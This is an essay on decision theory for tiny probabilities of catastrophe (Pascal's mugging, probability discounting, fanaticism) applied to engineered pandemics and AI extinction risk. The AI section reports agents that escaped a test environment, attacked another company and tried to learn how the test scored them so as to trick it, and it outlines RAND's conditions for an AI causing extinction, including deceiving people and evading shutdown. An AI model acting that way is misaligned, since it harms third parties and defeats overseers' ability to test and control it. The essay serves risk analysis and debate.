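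Natural diseases are a limited guide to the pathogens that people might design. A natural virus spreads if its hosts stay well enough to infect others, and evolution does not favour killing all of them. Someone trying to cause as many deaths as possible could try to combine a long period without symptoms with a high death rate, or release several diseases at once. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones.

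The second number is 300 times the first, and no record of past epidemics supports it. Ord presents it as his own judgment, based on how quickly biotechnology is advancing and how often dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult even for a skilled group, that very few groups have ever wanted to, and that the published evidence is too thin to support a figure as high as Ord's. People who work on these risks sometimes reply that they cannot describe the most worrying methods without helping someone use them. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to decide how far to trust an argument without being allowed to read it.

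## How small a probability can be ignored

According to Premise 3 of the argument for concern, high stakes can make up for a low probability. If they can make up for any probability, however low, then anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the world will end unless they give him their savings. He is almost certainly wrong, but they cannot be sure, and the world matters far more than their savings. If the argument implied that they should hand over the money, it would be wrong about this case, and critics could fairly question its conclusion about volcanoes too.

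### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. A mugger can use the same reasoning with finite threats and rewards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

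Yudkowsky chose such a large number because of a common formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. In this version, each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But adding another arrow takes only a few bits, so the stranger can raise the number of victims much faster than his story loses probability, and the expected number of deaths grows without limit.

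Some readers of the post thought that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might kill the people even if he gets his five dollars, or spare them if he doesn't. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. If that is even slightly true of a man who claims magic powers, the possibilities don't cancel exactly, and with so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference would outweigh the five dollars.

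The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. It holds ten livres, which are worth as much to Pascal as one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will also keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is

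1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more.

### Lower probabilities for larger claims

Pascal's mistake may be that he commits himself to a probability before he hears the offer. Earlier in the conversation, he is more careful. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise, and the mugger then offers him 2,000 times the contents of his wallet. Pascal replies that a payment of 20,000 livres is much less likely, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. When the mugger later offers him happy days, Pascal could also have said that he was less likely to receive a larger number of them.

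The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the chance of any particular person deciding the fate of N others should shrink in proportion to N, because only one of the N + 1 people involved can be the one who decides. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this reduction a "leverage penalty".

Suppose you give a 1 in 1 billion chance to a stranger's claim that he will save one life by magic if you pay him five dollars. With the penalty, a claim about N lives is N times less likely, so the expected number of lives saved is

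N × 1/(N × 1 billion) = one billionth of a life,

whether N is ten or has a hundred digits. If a life is worth $10 million, the offer is worth one cent, and the stranger gains nothing by raising N.

Yudkowsky worries that someone who applies this penalty could never learn that a very large claim was true. In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. He tears a fiery hole in the sky to prove his powers. His listener still refuses, because no evidence a human brain can take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. She would always find it more likely that her brain had malfunctioned. For the same reason, she would have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

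The problem is much smaller for numbers that fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived so far. The penalty makes the prior chance of being one of those people about 1 in 10^68. Evidence can overcome a prior that low. Any exact sequence of 226 coin tosses is about as improbable, yet someone who tosses a coin 226 times and writes down the results will rightly believe that the recorded sequence occurred. Yudkowsky could not find a better rule than Hanson's penalty combined with the one for complexity, though he remained dissatisfied with it. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* points out that penalizing large claims doesn't rule out every long shot, because evidence may later raise the probability.

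Hanson's penalty applies to claims that one person controls the fate of many. A volcano can kill ten thousand islanders without anyone controlling their fate, so the size of a disaster alone is no reason to apply the penalty. The probabilities of real disasters also don't always fall as fast as the penalty would imply. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, an epidemic that kills ten times as many people is about a quarter as likely, rather than a tenth.

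Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in 2011. He held that people should weigh a rough estimate against what they would have expected without it, and that the rougher the estimate, the less it should move them. Suppose that the net benefits of proposed precautions follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. If someone estimates that a new precaution will bring a benefit of X, with a typical error of s (both in millions of dollars), the best guess after combining the two is

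X / (1 + s²).

| Estimated benefit | Typical error | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $10 million | $10 million | about $99,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | about $1,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $5 million |

If the typical error grows along with the claimed value, larger claims soon lower the best guess of the true value. A careful estimate of $10 million should still count heavily. Karnofsky concluded that a project needs strong reasons to think it will help and cannot rely on the size of the stakes. He did not conclude that all work on existential risk is a bad investment.

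These results depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Under that assumption a true benefit of $1 billion is practically impossible, so the formula gives almost no weight to any claim of that size unless the evidence is extremely precise. If the benefits of precautions have a heavy tail, as deaths from epidemics do, large claims are more credible than the table implies.

Neither reply weakens a warning with a residual probability of 1 in 1,000 by much. That figure comes from a record of earlier warnings, and nobody has to invent a bigger disaster to keep the expected loss high. Following Price's advice to listen to the people who know a subject best would also mean ignoring the mugger. Yudkowsky regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes. He thinks Pascal's original wager fails because the probability is low, not because the stakes are high.

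### Treating small probabilities as zero

A simpler reply is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, which is called *probability discounting*. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, while thinking about what is now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. Someone who ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 counts only games that end within 13 tosses, and so values the game at $13.

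Later writers proposed particular thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk he thought no sensible man worried about. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who maximize expected utility in cases like Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. His threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

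The volcano's yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is above all three thresholds, and the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion is below them all. So a person could use any of the three to ignore the mugger and still listen to the vulcanologists. But Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's, and nobody has shown which threshold in that range is right.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers another reason to ignore very small probabilities, that the evidence is usually too coarse to tell them apart. Pascal puts the chance of receiving the happy days he is promised for his wallet at 1 in 10^16, but he has no evidence that distinguishes this from 1 in 10^19. With the first number he expects to gain about 100 days, and with the second only a tenth of a day, which is worth less than the wallet. This seems a better reason than a fixed threshold because it explains why he should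 stop calculating. It also doesn't justify ignoring a 1 in 1,000 chance when the record is long enough to support that figure.

The worst problem for any threshold is that people can divide one outcome into many. The queen's volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting this year, but only about a 1 in 365,000 chance of erupting on any given day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. If the queen considers each day separately and ignores that day's risk, she will ignore the risk for the whole year.

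Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest a repair called *tail discounting*, although they don't finally accept it. The chooser ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties. If earlier eruptions are slightly worse than later ones and the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the queen ignores about the first tenth of this year's risk and counts the rest.

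Tail discounting gives odd results near the threshold. It implies that a chance of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is slightly above it. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore will either still favour absurd long shots, as expected utility theory does, or make preferences circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That person might pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with. Cibinel adds that letting the threshold change with the situation doesn't solve the problem.

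### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory that escapes the problem has some drawback. They imagine a woman on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by just 0.1%.

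| Trades | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 9,205 | 10^9,205 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, and she almost certainly dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

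Any theory about such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory prefers a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain to any sure gain, however good the sure gain is and however tiny the chance.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a slight drop in the probability of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory can hold that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that A is not better than C.

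The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Starting from any sure prize, a finite number of such trades leads to a ticket whose chance of winning is as small as anyone likes, and each ticket is better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the sure prize, so the theory is reckless. The proof does not assume that anyone should maximize expected value, and it works just as well for lives saved as for years lived.

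Discounting makes a theory timid, but the woman still does badly by following it. With Buffon's threshold, she accepts 9,205 trades before refusing one, and by then she has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of living through the night. With Monton's, she accepts more than 35,000. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

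*Bounded utility*, a limit on how much value an outcome can have, does better here. Suppose that T extra years are worth T/(T + 100), so no life, however long, is worth more than 1. The woman then stops after the fifth trade, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 happy years. This seems wise, and the standard axioms of expected utility theory typically require such a limit.

A limit on value is less plausible when other people's lives are at stake. If the universe's value is already close to the limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find it absurd that events in remote galaxies long ago could make such a rescue trivial. They also describe a coin toss that gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, it would be a mistake to accept one extra second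 of misery on tails to raise the prize on heads to 10^80 happy years.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be matters for extinction only if the limit is low. Someone who thinks losing 8 billion lives is nearly a million times as bad as losing 8,000 will still care a great deal about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction.

### For and against fanaticism

Other philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call *fanaticism*. In *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), Petra Kosonen describes a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a life. The other has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves ten lives on average. Most people would choose the first, but a fanatic who maximizes expected value chooses the second.

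The most careful defence is Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments, as Kosonen presents it, relies on two principles that are hard to reject. The first is that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. The second is that uncertainty about distant places should not change a choice that cannot affect those places.

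An example shows how these lead to fanaticism. One ticket is drawn from 1,000 equally likely tickets. A safe option gives one person a happy life whichever ticket comes up. A risky option gives 1,001 people happy lives if ticket 1 comes up and does nothing otherwise. The draw also determines how many happy people live on a distant planet, from none with ticket 1 and one with ticket 2 up to 999 with ticket 1,000.

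If we choose the safe option, the total for both planets is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. If we choose the risky option, it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 999, or 1,001. The risky option replaces a total of 1,000 with 1,001, so it must be better. And if the distant planet is irrelevant to our choice, the risky option is also better without it. The same reasoning works for a draw from a trillion trillion tickets, where we would give up a certain happy life for a one in a trillion trillion chance of creating many more.

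Fanatics run into trouble with games that have infinitely many possible outcomes. The two principles can contradict each other in these games, which casts doubt on using them together, although Wilkinson has since defended a narrower version of the second principle that avoids the contradiction. Fanatics can also lose money for nothing. Suppose a fanatic owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives, with one extra life added to each prize. She thinks an unplayed game is better than any finite prize, so whatever she wins, she will pay $100 to exchange it for an ordinary game. If she knows this in advance, she will pay $50 now to prevent the exchange, even though she could have kept her original ticket for free.

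Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. This brings back Pascal's original wager, which the mugger example was supposed to make unnecessary.

Jacob Barrett is among the philosophers who defend moderation, which means rejecting fanaticism and so giving up at least one of the principles that lead to it. Kosonen thinks the debate is still inconclusive, and that it is unclear how much we can learn about finite choices from these infinite games. She thinks every alternative to fanaticism has serious problems too. So a case for preventing extinction is much stronger if it does not depend on fanaticism.

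### The chance of making a difference

Even someone who agrees that a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is too large to ignore may have almost no chance of preventing it. Suppose a safety programme would remove a tenth of this risk if a million people each gave $1,000. The programme would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Each contributor's share of this is 1 in 10 billion, far below Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's.

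Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a more realistic mugging based on such chances, in which a mugger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to the possible size of the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic. If 10^17 people might live in the future, as in Kent's estimate, and the pint has a 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction, buying it saves 100 lives on average. But buying the pint seems as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, like dropping the pencil, which Ord and colleagues saw no reason to avoid. The safety programme is a better choice than the pint only if there is a specific reason to think it will reduce the danger.

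If there is, the programme saves 800,000 lives on average out of the 8 billion people now alive, or 0.8 lives for each contributor's $1,000, which is an excellent return. Whether someone who discounts small probabilities can ignore it depends on how she applies her threshold. If she applies it to outcomes, she has to count the programme's effect, because the chance of extinction is above all three thresholds both without the programme (10 in 10,000) and with it (9 in 10,000). Her own contribution is part of that reduction. If she applies it to the chance that her own $1,000 will decide whether humanity survives, she will treat her contribution as worthless.

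If all million people reason in the second way, nobody contributes, and together they give up 800,000 expected lives to save $1,000 each. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen considers the collective reply that people should ask whether they have a large enough chance of making a difference together, not whether each of them does alone. This works well when many people face the same choice and their contributions add up, but it is less clear which people to include in the group. An extra contribution may also achieve nothing if the programme already has all the money it can spend, however good the group's chances are.

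People wear seat belts even though doing so on any given day is very unlikely to save their lives. On the road-death figure that Shulman and Thornley cite, an average American has about a 1 in 3 million chance of dying on the road each day. If a seat belt halves that risk, wearing one today has about a 1 in 6 million chance of preventing a death. Someone who ignored every probability below Condorcet's threshold would never wear one, and over fifty years this would add about 1 in 330 to their risk of dying on the road.

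In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) uses this kind of comparison to defend work on the long-term future. He struggles to think of a view that would undermine the usual projects without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But the comparison doesn't support large sacrifices. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 in 6 million risk of death is worth about $1.70, which easily justifies the second it takes to buckle up but not much more. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit.

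### Where the argument can avoid the dispute

The case for concern does not depend on this dispute if the whole response would lower the chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 10,000. That reduction would meet even Buffon's threshold and would on average save at least 800,000 people now alive. Only theories that cap value so low that billions of deaths hardly matter could dismiss it.

Buffon would ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000, and Condorcet any below 1 in 144,768. But ordinary safety practice takes smaller probabilities seriously. Britain, for example, sets a limit of one in a million a year for some small nuclear waste accidents. A one in a million chance of losing everyone now alive is still 8,000 expected deaths.

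If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, an expensive precaution makes sense only if future generations count heavily. At one in a quadrillion, the expected loss among people now alive is less than a hundred-thousandth of a life. The case for a precaution then depends entirely on an enormous future and a probability nobody can measure, and anyone who acts on it has to accept something close to fanaticism. While the dispute lasts, Kokotajlo himself considers it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at those odds.

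## The argument applied to extinction by AI

People who defend worrying about unlikely catastrophes most often have artificial intelligence in mind. They fear that AI systems will outperform people at almost every task while pursuing goals nobody intended, and will then kill everyone or take control permanently.

A busy person can find good reasons to ignore this warning without studying it. In 2019 a machine-learning researcher who takes it seriously posted a list of them online, because he thought they helped to explain why many of his colleagues had never considered it. One reader who already knew the case for concern replied that six of the rules still made them distinctly more sceptical:

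- People who predict that technology will bring doom have usually been wrong.
- Nobody has described concretely how the disaster would happen.
- Nobody can test the claim.
- The claim is too extreme.
- It has little to do with how existing AI systems behave.
- The danger is too far off for anyone to do useful work on it now.

Other rules on the list concerned the people giving the warning, who seemed to be outsiders rather than experts, and the warning's resemblance to science fiction.

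### What recent evidence does to these rules

The rules about testing and about existing systems have weakened the most. An *AI agent* is a program that chooses its own steps as it carries out a long task. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped their closed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could trick it. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

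The idea that an AI system would break rules to reach a goal could once be dismissed as speculation, but researchers can now count how often this happens and check whether a safeguard prevents it. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates evidence that a mechanism exists from evidence that it can end in extinction, and agents that cheat on a test provide only the first kind.

Suppose that, before such an incident, someone thought there was a 1% chance that AI would cause extinction. She also thought the incident was certain to happen if AI was that dangerous, and had a 50% chance of happening if it wasn't. After the incident, she should raise her estimate to about 2%. If she had thought the incident was equally likely either way, her estimate should stay the same.

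The rule that the danger is too far off to worry about has also weakened. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest results. The researchers estimated when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the typical answer as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. But the answer in the latest survey was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Neither date deserves much trust, because the two questions sound nearly the same and got very different answers.

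After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that AI development there was already going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report to protect its secrets. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions systems that can propose and test improvements to themselves, but cautions that such results alone do not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

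The date matters less than it used to because researchers can now study agents that escape from tests. This weakens fergusq's objection that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

Some of the warnings come from within the field. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Several of the field's best-known scientists signed it. Their signatures are evidence that the warning has expert support, unlike letters from cranks. They don't show how likely extinction is, because the statement gave no probability.

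Events in 2025 and 2026 did not change the strengths or weaknesses of the rule that prophets of doom are usually wrong. The claim that everyone will die is as extreme as before. People have suggested several ways extinction might begin, but the later steps remain vague, so the complaint that nobody has described how it would happen is only partly answered.

### Where the 10% comes from

The number people quote most often comes from the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023 one version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September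 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that another quarter put it at 1% or less.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from machines that could do everything were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

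In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a separate group of superforecasters about a different disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

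| Who answered | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
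| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). None of these questions was about extinction alone. The researchers' 10% could include a future in which people live comfortably but never again control their own affairs, and the panel's figure could include a disaster that left seven billion survivors.

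AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction itself vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that extinction by AI was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, with a chance below 0.01%. Paul Christiano gives no figure but sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

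Most of these numbers are far above 1 in 1,000, and the researchers' median is a hundred times higher. People who worry about AI therefore usually deny that their case depends on tiny probabilities, which is how Price answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging. LeCun's estimate is an exception, and so is the expert panel's estimate of a 0.08% chance of a disaster by 2030 if progress is slow.

In Alexander's stories, everyone can agree that the rule is right 999 times in 1,000 and then ask whether that is good enough. But if the researchers' median is roughly right, a rule of dismissing warnings about AI could be wrong one time in ten. Anyone defending the rule has to explain why the researchers' estimates deserve so little weight.

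### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count earlier fires, and an astronomer can calculate an orbit. Estimates of extinction by AI rest only on people's judgment, because there are no earlier cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Nobody can test that judgment against outcomes, because a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 0.01% will have the same record until the disaster happens.

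Even people who give high figures admit that the risk is hard to estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". AI Impacts warns that expert opinion may be inaccurate on a question like this.

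The people who answer may not be typical either. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses to take part in its latest survey, and about 10% replied. Of those who replied, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. If nobody else invited would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%. Such a large difference is unlikely, but we cannot rule it out from the replies alone. The survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

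People sampled in other ways give very different answers. At a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which mostly interviewed people it knew and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

Wording matters too, although perhaps less than critics expect. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that AI Impacts' question about extinction encourages people to see AI as a threat. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. This difference is real but much smaller than the one between the researchers and the Harvard audience. The questions about dates were more sensitive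 to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions that two ways of asking when machines could do all human work produced answers more than 69 years apart.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models, which are AI systems that produce text, the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%. Because these models learn from text that people have written, including articles about the surveys, their agreement adds little evidence, like that of advisers who all rely on the same source.

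Hanania concludes that experts in this field can't agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to trust. That is fair, but rejecting all the estimates doesn't show that the risk is small. To dismiss the warning as less likely than 1 in 1,000, an outsider would need evidence for that number, which is no easier to find than evidence for 10%. If she thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right, her own probability should be about 5%, not 0.01%.

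Low estimates can also mislead because some already assume that precautions will be taken. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Some people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. To decide whether to take a precaution, people need the probability of disaster without it.

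Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because estimates of the probability are unreliable, governments should prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability is. In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and companies take decades to reorganize their work around a new technology. They think this leaves time to adapt, and they favour making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents over trying to stop the spread of AI.

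Most businesses will probably change slowly. OpenAI's agents, however, attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could adopt them. Slow adoption protects people from what AI does in offices and factories, but it helps much less if an agent escapes from the laboratory that made it.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, doubted that a very capable AI system could kill everyone, even if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that his team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. The team then looked for a scenario that would disprove this.

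RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. It concludes that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but can't be ruled out. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important machinery in the physical world, deceive people or win their help for long enough to succeed, and keep itself running after people were gone. These requirements make extinction less likely than a disaster that kills a great many people. Governments can watch for signs that they are being met, but can't derive a probability of extinction from them.

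The AI scientists Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a similar case in the magazine *Noema*. They call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and describe several "checkpoints" that would have to come first. AI depends on people to build its data centres and to provide power, chips and repairs, so it would gain nothing from killing them until machines could run every mine, factory and power station. It could not kill people on a large scale unless someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. They argue that people would see each of these changes coming and could stop it.

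Like Zvi's defence of the security guard, this argument works only if the danger becomes obvious in time. Building automated mines and factories would take many years, and nobody could miss it. A new virus might give much less warning. Hinton lists "very nasty" viruses among the things an AI could design, and a person who used an AI system to make one would not need the system afterwards. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to preserve people because it needs them, but that assumes the AI has sensible goals. To cause extinction, a virus would still have to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, and no disease on record has come close to doing that.

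Philosophers have tried turning the question round. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

- Technical limits prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off.

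They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger passes through all four. To estimate the chance of this, they ask how likely each protection is to fail if the ones before it have failed, and multiply the results. If each has an even chance of failing, the chance of destruction is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

Four equally good protections would reduce the risk of extinction by AI to 1 in 1,000 only if each had about an 82% chance of working when the earlier ones had failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in such protections.

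An 82% chance may be more to ask of each protection than it sounds, because if one fails, the others are probably more likely to fail too. If AI has become extremely powerful, and people have neither banned it nor managed to give it safe goals, they may not be very good at catching it either. On the other hand, someone convinced by Vermeer's doubts could put most of her confidence in the first protection, because Cappelen and colleagues call an AI "extremely powerful" only if it could threaten humanity's survival. They also look ahead several thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as failures to survive, so an estimate made this way should be higher than one for extinction this century.

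### Price and the editors of *Nature*

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price wrote "Big bang, low bar" largely in response. According to Price, the editors called talk of extinction fearmongering. They also suggested that it distracted from the real issues and helped technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investors and weakens the case for regulation.

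Price criticises *Nature*'s editors for dismissing the possibility that AI will cause extinction without assembling expertise to match that of the scientists they were dismissing, such as Stuart Russell. He does not claim that AI will cause extinction, but he argues that when a mistake could kill eight billion people, the editors of such an influential journal need to be extremely sure before they tell people to stop discussing the danger. He also asks why people should not care about present and future risks together, since the same laws will have to deal with both.

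Governments pass only so many laws each year, and scientists can study only so many problems. Richards and colleagues therefore expect that making extinction by AI a global priority would take attention away from surveillance, disinformation, lost jobs and biased decisions, which are already hurting people. They accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile, and object only to ranking the risk alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They point out that an asteroid could wipe us out, but societies spend relatively little on defence against one because a large impact is so unlikely.

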